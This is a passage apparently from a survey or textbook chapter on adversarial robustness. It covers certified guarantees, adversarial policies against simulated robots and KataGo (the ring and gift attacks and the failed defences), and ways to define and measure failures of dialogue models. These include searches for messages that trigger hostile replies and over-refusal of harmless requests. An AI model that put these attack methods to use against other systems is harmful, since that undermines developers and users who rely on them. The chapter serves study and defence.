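In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) trained agents to have stronger certificates by widening the gap between the two highest Q-values. Adding this goal to ordinary Q-learning made the network overestimate its Q-values, so they trained one network in the usual way and a second to imitate its choices with a wider gap. They tested noise levels from 0.2 to 1.0 on CartPole, from 0.4 to 2.0 on Highway, and of 0.05 and 0.1 on three Atari games, where brightness runs from 0 to 1. The largest gain was on a version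 of CartPole where the agent sees five frames at once. At a noise level of 0.4, the guaranteed return doubled for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. The Atari gains were smaller, and training took about twice as long on most tasks.

### What the guarantees cover

For agents that see images, the certified changes are tiny. At a noise level of 0.1, a budget of 0.5σ is 0.05. This is enough to change one pixel in one frame by about 13 of the 256 brightness steps. Spread over 100 frames of 84 × 84 pixels, it allows a change of only 0.00006 per pixel. The attack by Huang and colleagues, which changed every pixel by 0.001, would need a budget of 0.84 over 100 frames. At that budget, more than eight times the noise level, the guaranteed success rate is practically zero. Agents trained with SA regularisation or RADIAL withstood changes larger than 0.001 per pixel, but this was shown only for the attacks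 that researchers tried.

All the certificates for observations assume a limit on how far the observed values can change. A printed patch usually exceeds this limit, since turning a 10 × 10 square from black to white moves a single frame by a distance of 10. The guarantee doesn't cover an opponent's legal moves, because they change the true state and the agent may observe them accurately. It also depends on the test episodes resembling the ones the agent will face, so it doesn't apply to a robot on a kind of floor that wasn't in the tests.

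There is no obvious way to measure how far a reworded sentence is from the original. In principle, the policy-smoothing theorem could apply to a conversation, with "no harmful reply" as the outcome, if the system added Gaussian noise to the word embeddings. The guarantee would cover small changes to the embeddings, but replacing one word with a synonym can change them much more.

Some guarantees exist for language models, but they cover other kinds of change. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) certify models against random variations in a prompt. They fine-tune the model to remove the average shift that such variations cause in the outputs of its internal modules. Their guarantee doesn't protect against an attacker who searches for the worst variation.

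*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) deals with deliberate attacks on the training data instead of the prompt. It builds on a method for classifiers that trains many models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Changing one training example affects only one model, which can at most switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up, cutting the lead by two. If the winner has 60 votes and the runner-up 41, changing any nine examples cannot change the result.

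Applying this to text word by word is difficult because changing one word affects the probabilities of all the words after it. It would also count harmless changes as failures, such as a reply that begins with "To" instead of "You". The guarantee is therefore that an attacker may change the wording but can't push the reply into a set of harmful texts defined in advance. It doesn't cover harmful replies outside that set.

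## Opponents that act in the same environment, from simulated robots to Go

Limiting false observations does not protect an agent from an opponent who changes the environment itself. For example, a pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car, or a trader can place orders that move a price, without touching the agent's sensors or software. Researchers study these encounters as two-player games.

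### Two players, one reward

In a two-player zero-sum Markov game, both players see the state s and choose actions a₁ and a₂. The next state is s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a₁, a₂). The first player receives the reward r(s, a₁, a₂) and the second receives −r(s, a₁, a₂). Board games fit this description too, since the waiting player has nothing to choose.

Let R(μ, ν) be the first player's expected return when the players follow the policies μ and ν. If there are finitely many states and actions and later rewards count for less, then

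max over μ of min over ν of R(μ, ν) = min over ν of max over μ of R(μ, ν)

The first player can guarantee this return, and the second can prevent a higher one. A pair of policies that achieves both is a Nash equilibrium. Here the players see the true state, so each has a policy whose worst case is the best possible from every state. An SA-MDP may have no such policy, because the agent can receive the same observation in different states.

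In a simplified penalty kick, the kicker and the goalkeeper each choose left or right, and the kicker scores if they choose differently. The kicker's equilibrium strategy is to pick each side half the time, which scores half the time whatever the goalkeeper does. A kicker who goes left 60% of the time scores only 40% of the time against a goalkeeper who always dives left. The kicker's exploitability is the gap between the equilibrium scoring rate and this worst case, which is 0.1. The goalkeeper who exploits this kicker can still be a weak player, because a kicker who always goes right would score against him every time.

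An attacker can train such an opponent with ordinary reinforcement learning while keeping the victim's policy fixed, as when training adversaries that alter observations.

### Training a robot while an adversary pushes it

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used such a game to prepare robots for conditions that differ from the simulation. A real floor may be more slippery, or the robot heavier, and nobody can list every such difference in advance. But many of them act like an extra force on the robot. More friction, for example, acts like a force on the feet that opposes their movement. The researchers therefore trained a second agent to push the robot at chosen points, such as Hopper's foot or HalfCheetah's torso and feet. They limited the force, just as ε limits the change to an image.

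The robot and the adversary trained in turn, as agent and adversary later did in ATLA. The adversary's pushes made physical sense. When a cart stood still with its pole tilted, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast with its pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to stay under the pole.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different starting weights. When no adversary pushed the robot, adversarial training gave a better average policy than ordinary training on all four of the harder tasks. The difference between the best policies was smaller. Adversarial training raised the best policy's return from 5,093 to 5,444 on HalfCheetah and from 5,418 to 5,854 on Walker, but hardly changed it on Hopper and Swimmer. On Hopper, the main benefit was that fewer training runs turned out badly.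 The adversarially trained robots also coped better with changes to their mass or the friction of the floor, although neither had varied during training. This robustness to physical changes is better evidence for the method than the robots' success against new adversaries, which resembled the ones they had trained with.

Attacks on observations ruined Hopper's training in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Pushes may be easier to learn from because the robot's observations stay accurate, so it can still find out which action suits each state. But Pinto and colleagues warned that large forces make learning unstable and that a strong enough adversary can make the task impossible.

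Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, examined this instability in a two-legged robot learning to run. Under the standard method, the robot spent much of its training close to falling, with its torso low and tilted and its speed near zero. It learned little about running from there. Their method, RACER, changes the adversary's reward to

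−(r + R(s))

where r is the robot's reward and R(s) measures how much danger the robot is already in. For example, if a torso height below 1.2 counts as dangerous and has a weight of 2, a height of 0.9 costs the adversary 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 at that step. The adversary therefore does better to attack while the robot is stable. When Wu and colleagues instead made the attacks stronger in dangerous states, training went much worse. The idea resembles reward-preserving attacks, which also ease off where a mistake would be fatal, but here the designer has to decide which measurements indicate danger.

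RACER also changes how the robot estimates returns. The underlying algorithm trains two value networks and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single network tends to overestimate. Under attack, the two estimates diverge and the lower one becomes too low. For example, if the networks give 10 and 6 when the true value is 8, the robot learns from 6. To counter this, RACER penalises large differences between the two estimates.

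Wu and colleagues then froze each finished robot and trained a new adversary against it. RACER's average return was 300 on the running task, compared with 258 for the original method. It was 190 against 153 on a task where Hopper stands up, and 310 against 268 on a running task for a cheetah-like robot. On the easiest task, balancing a pole, all the better methods scored about 498. Each average comes from only five training runs, and on the Hopper task the standard deviation was as large as the average. The disagreement penalty also had an erratic effect. Compared with no penalty, weights of 0.01 and 0.0001 improved results on all four tasks, but a weight of 0.001 made them worse on all four. RACER probably makes training steadier, but these results don't show by how much.

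### Winning without standing up

Gleave and colleagues' adversary could act only through its own body, whereas Pinto and colleagues' could push the robot in ways no real opponent could. The victims were simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, against earlier versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million steps. The adversary trained against a frozen victim for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. It had no access to the victim's weights and was rewarded only at the end of each game, based on whether it won or lost.

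In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. A normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, and the adversary stopped it in 86%. The adversary never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent from the runner by replacing the opponent's position in the runner's observations with a typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of games but did worse against a normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. The adversary had therefore won through what the runner observed, even though every observation was accurate. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of these games, so strange behavior alone was not enough, and the adversary had found particular postures that made this runner's network fail.

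The attack was weaker in a sumo game, where a player who falls loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did. The attack did poorly when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because a four-legged opponent's pose takes only 15 numbers to describe, compared with 24 for a humanoid, which leaves less to manipulate. But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

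When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against the adversary, the adversary's win rate fell to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to get past normal blockers. Training against a mix of both opponents worked better, although normal blockers then won 57% of games, up from 47%. New adversaries trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the original had, but they had to lie in the runner's way and trip it instead of confusing it from a distance. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that retraining had protected the runner against one kind of attack, and that repeating it on a larger scale might protect it against the rest.

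### A ring of stones

The simulated robots were less skilled than people, so their weaknesses might have come from poor training alone. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. Touching stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group and removes it from the board by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

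KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses the network to explore how the game might continue. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary from random weights against a frozen KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. When the adversary searched ahead, it used its own network for its own moves and KataGo's network for KataGo's replies. The adversary first played older, weaker versions of KataGo that did no search, and moved on to harder ones as it started to win.

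The first weakness the adversary found was almost a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass while behind on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo had used. Wang and colleagues then added a rule limiting when KataGo could pass, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They then repeated the attack on the patched program.

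The new adversary won with what Wang and colleagues call a cyclic attack. It lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a closed ring, and then it surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo has many easy chances to save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures all of it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

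The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the adversary took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and some of the same researchers later estimated 10%. Yet the adversary is a poor player that loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats.

People can also use the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games on a public server, without help from a computer. The researcher won even after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would practically never lose. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs, though a player this weak should have won none. People have since used the ring to beat both programs.

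### Practising from dangerous positions

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They had three reasons to expect success. An attacker can only make legal moves, so it has few options. A perfect player would be both strong and impossible to exploit, so ordinary skill and robustness don't inherently conflict. And a novice needs only a short explanation to learn how to stop the cyclic attack.

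KataGo's developer had already introduced one defence. From December 2022, about one in 1,250 of KataGo's practice games began from a hand-written position with a cyclic attack under way. The developer added more positions as players found other versions of the attack, until a few tenths of a percent of games began this way. By May 2023, this training let KataGo beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website.

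The defense did not work against adversaries that trained further against the defended program. Wang and colleagues' retrained version won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 network, which had trained on cyclic positions for a year, with a new cyclic adversary that won 65% of games. They also found a different attack, which they call the gift attack. KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two of its stones. Normally KataGo could take one back at once, but the rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier board position, and here recapturing would do so. A group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost then survives. A human player would not offer the stones, but KataGo does, although it trained under this rule and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids.

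In February 2024, the developer added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, another adversary that used a larger, longer ring was winning 75% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-written positions cover only known attacks. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated the search, much as Gleave and colleagues had suggested. They first trained KataGo against the original adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, so that it would not forget how to play normally. This takes more computation than starting from prepared positions but requires no knowledge of Go.

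Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against, usually in more than 95% of games, and still beat all the earlier ones. But the next adversary then learned to beat it. The final adversary won 59% of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits. All the adversaries used a ring, but its size, its position and the stones inside it varied in ways that a human player would hardly notice.

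That final adversary was developed through a long series of earlier attackers, which a real attacker would not have. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained another that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo, starting from an early stage of the original attack, before it used a ring. The new adversary still developed an attack that used a ring, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits after 5% as much computation as the defence had used.

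The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. The 2022 network from which the defended program started won 66% of games against it with equal search. Tseng and colleagues had accepted some loss of strength by devoting so many games to the adversary. Nothing in Go requires this loss, so better training might avoid it.

### A network that sees the whole board

All the programs known to be vulnerable to the ring probably use convolutional networks, in which each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network may learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups. A vision transformer, a network that can compare distant parts of an image directly, might avoid this.

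No strong transformer-based Go program existed, so Tseng and colleagues trained one by self-play. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 × 11, so distance across the board can't be the only cause.

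A network that mixes the two designs by alternating convolutional and transformer layers, described in *ResTNet* (2024), did somewhat better. A cyclic attack that succeeded about 70% of the time on average against the ordinary design succeeded much less often against this one. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), which presents the same research, reports that the network was also better at recognising ladders, which are chases that can run diagonally across the whole board. The researchers froze each network and trained only a small added part to detect ladders, which works only if the frozen layers already contain the information. The mixed design therefore probably represents long shapes better. But Tseng and colleagues note that it remained vulnerable to known cyclic positions, and a known attack is an easier test than an adversary trained against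 the new network.

The table gives the results for adversaries that trained against the program they attacked. The last column compares the adversary's computation with the victim's, counting training the adversary inherited from earlier versions. This comparison matters because anyone can beat a Go program by using more computation than its developers did, and even a copy of the victim would win half its games against it.

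| Defence | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's wins | Adversary's share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| None (2022) | Original ring | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| Seeded positions, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
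| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Last in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Last in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | New to the series | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

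The transformer's 467% is high mainly because the transformer had little training, rather than because the defence succeeded. Most of the adversary's computation had gone into the original attack on KataGo. Adapting the adversary to the transformer took about 410 days on one graphics processor, compared with 563 for training the transformer.

### What more search can do

More search made every defended program harder to beat, and the gift attack also weakened as KataGo searched more. Looking further ahead gives KataGo a better chance of finding the capture in time. The adversary that was new to the nine-round series won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. More search also makes attacks take more computation to train. Training that adversary to beat 1,024 visits instead of 256 took slightly more than four times the computation, mainly because each practice game took longer.

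But stopping the strongest ring attacks with search takes a lot of computation. Against the undefended KataGo, going from 4,096 visits to ten million, about 2,400 times as many, cut the original adversary's win rate only from 97% to 72%. At ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. One likely reason the extra search helps so little is that the network determines which continuations the search explores. If the network evaluates a ring as safe, the search spends little time on the moves that would show it isn't.

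Tseng and colleagues propose a way to judge whether search helps enough. They increase a program's search while it plays a copy of itself with fixed search, and measure how quickly its win rate rises. A robust program's win rate should rise at least as quickly against an adversary. None of the three defended programs met this standard against its strongest adversary. The adversaries themselves didn't need much search. The original adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits, and more visits did not help.

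### Why the defences did not generalise

A person can defend against every version of the cyclic attack in the same way, by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring runs out of empty points. KataGo's training seems to have taught it to handle only particular rings. It beat every adversary it had trained against but lost to new ones whose rings had a different size or different stones inside. The reading-comprehension model that Jia and Liang retrained had failed similarly when they moved the misleading sentence to the start of the paragraph.

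Tseng and colleagues define a precise standard for comparing programs with people. A program is human-robust if even an all-knowing observer could never find a moment at which an ordinarily skilled person, taking over some decisions without hindsight, would reliably get a much better result. A human-robust program can still lose to a stronger one, but not through a mistake that an ordinary player would avoid. None of the defended Go programs meets this standard, because an amateur can stop these attacks virtually every time.

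To find the source of the mistake, Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on a position that contained a ring with its activity on one in which a single changed stone broke the ring. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few places in the 26th. Training on seeded positions changed the activity in much the same places. The defence therefore affected a part of the network that matters for rings, but the later defeats show that it did not fix the problem in general.

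Self-play may cause this weakness. When a program plays a copy of itself, both sides misjudge rings in the same way, so neither learns to build one as a trap or loses games by ignoring one. The transformer also trained by self-play, so its defeat is consistent with this explanation, but also with a weakness shared by neural networks in general.

A network trained without self-play can also do well in ordinary games and badly against an opponent that picks the right legal moves. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 language-model-style networks on recorded chess games to continue games written as lists of moves. At each turn, the adversary chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. One network, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal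 move in 17% of games when its own preferred legal moves were played against it, but in 97% of games against the adversary. All 24 networks had such failures. The networks were small, and learning the rules from lists of moves is a different task from winning, so the result doesn't explain KataGo's mistake.

Nine rounds may also have been too few. Training KataGo to resist a known attack took little computation, but finding the next attack took 18 times as much. Every round also produced another ring attack, so KataGo's training included little variety. Tseng and colleagues think that a large and varied enough collection of attacks might still work, if finding them took less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method, MADRID, that searches for varied situations in which a trained agent fails, without training an adversary or using gradients. This would avoid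 the step that takes the most computation, but MADRID finds starting situations, which an opponent would still have to bring about.

Other suggestions change how the program learns. It could train against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself, or use methods designed to find an equilibrium, which have worked in poker and the board game Stratego. It could also keep learning while people attack it. All the attacks on KataGo relied on a frozen victim that the adversary could practise against for as long as necessary.

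### Later games against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, winning the last game by 11.5 points (Kang, 2026, *Ten Years After the AlphaGo Shock*). He won by playing well, without using the ring. *Korean Go Player Shin Jin-seo Defeats the AI KataGo* (*Yangcheng Evening News*, 2026) reports that he started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. The match therefore suggests that KataGo is still stronger than any human in an even game.

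A month later, the former world number one Ke Jie said in a live broadcast that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be very bad at the game. According to the news site Ifeng's report, *Eight-Time Go Champion Ke Jie Shares a Sure Way to Beat AI* (2026), he described messy moves that lead the program along until it loses, even when it starts with nine extra stones. He credited the method to people who had pitted very weak programs against strong ones. His description, including the nine stones, closely matches what Wang and colleagues did in 2023, so he may have been describing their results rather than a new test. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024, and Ke's remarks don't establish whether later networks still lose to the ring.

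## What counts as a failure when the output is free text

There are no rules for deciding whether a reply in a conversation is a failure, as there are for deciding whether KataGo has lost a game of Go. Henderson and colleagues called this an open problem in 2017. Without an error rate, text-generating systems have no accepted definition of an adversarial example. Researchers could measure how much an altered message lowers the probability the system gives to a person's actual reply, but a lower probability may only mean that the system would word the same reply differently.

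Henderson and colleagues compared meanings instead. They trained one model on Reddit discussions of films and another on discussions of politics, and chose 20 messages for each. They made 1,000 versions of every message by adding, removing or replacing a character, and six more by paraphrasing it. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the misspelled messages about films scored 0.93 against the originals, but the replies to them scored 0.67 against the original replies. For paraphrases, the figures were 0.84 and 0.64. The politics model's replies changed less, scoring 0.75 for misspellings and 0.77 for paraphrases.

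As with the replies about *Inside Out*, a change alone does not make a reply a failure. When asked whether it liked *Mad Max*, the film model replied that the film was decent. When the question was paraphrased and the title changed to "Max Mad", it called the film one of its favourites and an accurate portrayal of a mother learning that her son is a sociopath. The second reply is a failure because it describes a different film, which we can tell without looking at the first.

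### Four definitions and two hard cases

Researchers have mostly used four definitions of failure. In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) use two that Jia and Liang had applied to reading comprehension. A dialogue system is over-sensitive if its reply changes when the meaning of the message has not, and over-stable if its reply stays the same when the meaning has changed. In *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, He and Glass (2018) list replies that a system should never give, whatever the user writes. Most recent work on language models uses a judge model to score whether a reply is a failure, usually because it is harmful.

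Each definition works poorly for some cases. For example, one customer might write "My dog died this morning, how do I cancel his insurance?" while another asks for the procedure for ending a pet policy after a death. Both need the same instructions, but a good system would also express sympathy to the first. In another case, a user might ask how to kill a frozen program, and the system refuses because the question looks violent.

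| A system fails if | Sympathy for one customer only | Refusal to explain how to kill a program |
|---|---|---|
| its reply changes but the meaning of the message has not | Failure, wrongly | No failure if it refuses every wording |
| its reply stays the same but the meaning has changed | No failure | Failure if a violent request gets the same refusal |
| its reply is on a forbidden list | No failure | No failure |
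| a judge model scores its reply as harmful | No failure | No failure |

For the insurance question, we could compare only the instructions and ignore the tone, but someone has to decide first which part of a reply must stay the same. Over-stability is similarly hard to judge, because "Which version do you have?" is a sensible reply both to a user who wants to install a program and to one who wants to uninstall it.

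The refusal is harder to deal with, because a definition of failure based only on harm makes it the safest reply. Rando and colleagues point out that a system that refuses everything would be safe but useless. Classifiers can also mistake harmless text for harmful text. When Henderson and colleagues ran a hate-speech detector on support chats, it classified talk of "killing" processes as hate speech, and they had to correct the results. A test for harmful replies therefore needs a matching test for over-refusal, which also makes it harder to train a system to be safe.

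### Swapped words, paraphrases and negations

Niu and Bansal tested for over-sensitivity and over-stability on the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a million support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. They compared each model reply with the human reply, using one F1 score for technical verbs such as "install" and another for technical nouns such as "root". On unaltered messages, their main model, VHRED, scored 5.94 out of 100 for verbs and 3.52 for nouns, better than earlier systems.

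Five of the edits should leave the reply unchanged: swapping neighbouring words, dropping common words such as "the", replacing words with synonyms ("bought a bike" became "purchased a bicycle"), paraphrasing whole sentences with a neural network, and adding grammar errors such as a verb in the wrong tense. Two other edits should change the reply: negating a verb, and replacing a word with its opposite, such as "install" with "uninstall". The table gives VHRED's scores for verbs and nouns under three combinations of training and test data.

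| Edit | Ordinary training, altered test | Training on the edit, altered test | Training on the edit, ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | 6.10 / 3.42 | 6.47 / 3.64 | 6.42 / 3.74 |
| Dropped words | 5.49 / 3.44 | 6.23 / 3.82 | 6.29 / 3.71 |
| Synonyms | 5.38 / 3.18 | 6.39 / 3.83 | 6.32 / 3.87 |
| Paraphrases | 4.25 / 2.48 | 5.89 / 3.60 | 6.11 / 3.66 |
| Wrong grammar | 5.60 / 3.09 | 5.93 / 3.67 | 6.05 / 3.69 |
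| These five together | – | – | 6.74 / 3.97 |
| Negation | 6.06 / 3.42 | 5.01 / 3.12 | 6.07 / 3.46 |
| Opposites | 5.85 / 3.56 | 5.43 / 3.43 | 5.98 / 3.56 |

VHRED was over-sensitive to all of the first five edits except swapped words. Paraphrases hurt its performance the most, perhaps partly because they were imperfect. Human raters gave them an average of 3.26 out of 5, and some paraphrases left out information.

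Training on any one of these five edits raised scores on messages with that edit and on ordinary messages. Training on all five together gave the best ordinary scores. Human raters preferred that model's replies in 49% of comparisons and the original model's in 28%. They did not prefer the model trained on synonyms, although its scores had risen. A second model, trained partly by reinforcement learning to avoid generic replies, also improved on ordinary messages. It gained most from training on swapped words, which raised its two scores from 5.67 to 6.36 and from 3.73 to 4.39.

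It is less clear whether this training would stop an attacker. Swapped words had not hurt VHRED, yet training on them raised its ordinary scores, so the edits may have helped mainly by making the training data more varied. Niu and Bansal also started from a model that was already trained, and their main comparison does not include a model given the same extra training on unaltered messages. As in Jia and Liang's retraining, they did not search for the edits that hurt the current model most.

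Over-stability needs a different kind of training. If a model learns to give the original reply to the negated message, it becomes more over-stable. Niu and Bansal therefore added this term to the loss:

max(0, 0.1 + log P(reply | altered message) − log P(reply | original message))

The term is zero only if the original reply is at least 1.1 times as likely after the original message as after the altered one. Before this training, negations and opposites had no significant effect on the scores. Afterwards, VHRED's scores on negated messages fell to 5.01 and 3.12, which is an improvement because the old reply no longer fits the negated message. Its ordinary scores hardly changed.

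However, a lower score shows only that the replies differed more from the old ones, not that they suited the new messages. A system that responded to every "not" with nonsense would do just as well. The evidence that VHRED was over-stable before this training is also weak. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, its replies to negated messages scored 0.69 when compared with its ordinary replies, about the same as its replies to messages with swapped words (0.71). The replies did change, but the F1 scores barely did, because the replies had so little in common with the human ones.

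A task called CoCoA gave much clearer evidence. Two programs each have a private list and must find the one entry that appears on both by sending messages and making guesses. They normally succeeded 94% of the time. When Niu and Bansal replaced every word of the messages with a random one, the programs still succeeded 82% of the time. When the researchers kept the names of list items and randomised the rest, the success rate was 95%. The programs were therefore ignoring everything except the names, which could not have been seen from the task score alone.

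Niu and Bansal also tried changing the model instead of its training data. They split words into common pieces, so that "cakes" becomes "cake" and "s", which cut the vocabulary by about three quarters. A wrong ending then changes only some of a word's pieces. Grammar errors did not significantly lower this model's scores, which went from 5.99 and 3.66 to 5.86 and 3.54. Splitting words protected the model against grammar errors but not against the other edits.

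### Replies that a system should never give

With a list of forbidden replies, researchers can count a failure whenever the system produces one of them, without comparing replies with each other. He and Glass built a list of 1,000 hostile sentences by varying 200 basic ones, for example turning "shut up" into "oh shut up". For each sentence, they searched for a message that would make a dialogue system produce it, changing the message one word at a time. To check the search, they also ran it on 500 replies that a system trained on Ubuntu chats had given. It found a message that triggered the reply for 65% or 83% of them, depending on the system's design, so a failed search is some evidence, but not proof, that no such message exists.

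When the Ubuntu systems used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word, the search could not make them produce any sentence on the list. But dialogue systems often sample, drawing each word at random according to its probability, so He and Glass also counted a hit when a forbidden sentence was at least as likely, per word, as real replies in the test data. In one Ubuntu system they found hits for 58% of the list, and for 49% when the message also had to resemble something a user might write.

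Users may still rarely see these sentences. In that system, the typical probability of a word in a real reply was about 1 in 51. At that rate, a four-word threat and the marker that ends it would appear about once in 340 million replies. Any particular polite reply of that length is about as rare, because so many replies are possible. The risk to users depends on the combined probability of all hostile replies, including the many that are not on the list.

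The Ubuntu chats were mostly friendly, but users often discussed killing processes, and one of the hits was "i will kill you". More than 70% of the sentences that met a stricter test, which required every word to be likely, appeared nowhere in the training data. He and Glass explain that training shows a system what to say but not what to avoid. They listed whole sentences because single words such as "kill" are often harmless. A whole sentence can also be right in another setting. For example, a translation system should produce a threat if the original text contains one.

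### Comparing many replies

When a system samples its words, comparing one reply to each of two wordings of a question can be misleading. Suppose the system praises a film in half its replies and criticises it in the other half, however the user words the question. The two replies will then disagree half the time, even though the wording has no effect.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare many replies to an original message with many replies to an altered version. They turn each reply into an embedding that represents its meaning, then measure how similar the replies to the original are to one another and to the replies to the altered version. If the edit has no effect, the two sets of similarities should look alike. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffle all the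 replies into two random groups and count how often a difference that large appears.

They applied this test to advice about heart disease. The advice should not change after some edits, such as a new name for the patient, but should change after others, such as a different cholesterol level. A model is over-sensitive if the test often detects a change after the harmless edits, and over-stable if it seldom detects one after the important edits. The best model depended on how much over-sensitivity was acceptable. The test detected changes after more of the important edits for Phi-3 than for any other model when the limit on false detections was 1%, and for Mistral-7B when it was 5%.

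Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the worst case for any model f as

max over x′ in C(x) of d(f(x), f(x′))

Here C(x) is the perturbation set and d is a distance between outputs. For a classifier, d is 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise. For a language model, f(x) is a probability distribution over all possible replies. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) measures how far a small change to the input shifts the model's probabilities at each step of the reply.

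But the probabilities can shift without the meaning changing. In an example from Rauba and colleagues, "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" make the same recommendation in different words. Any such distance also measures only over-sensitivity, so a system that ignores the user has a distance of zero and counts as perfectly robust, much as the coin-toss policy in the three-state world lost nothing to its adversary.

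A comparison of typical replies can also miss rare failures. If a system fails in one reply out of 100, it has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of failing at least once in 100 tries, but only an 18% chance in 20 tries. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, compared greedy decoding with 1,024 sampled replies to a harmful request. For all three models they tested, the sampled replies were more toxic on average than the greedy one. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that this gap grows as models become more capable, so stronger models can look safest when testers examine only the greedy reply.

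Scholten and colleagues also calculate how high the failure rate could still be after testing. If n samples contain no failures, the rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence, which is 3% for 100 samples and 0.3% for 1,024. This limit applies only to the message they tested.

Sampling can also estimate the risk while a model is still writing. The same opening words may lead to a safe reply or an unsafe one, so *ProbGuard* (2026) samples many endings to estimate the probability of an unsafe one. A second model learns to predict this probability from the early word probabilities. Stopping risky replies after ten steps kept the success rate of six kinds of attack at or below 1%.

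### How reliable judge models are

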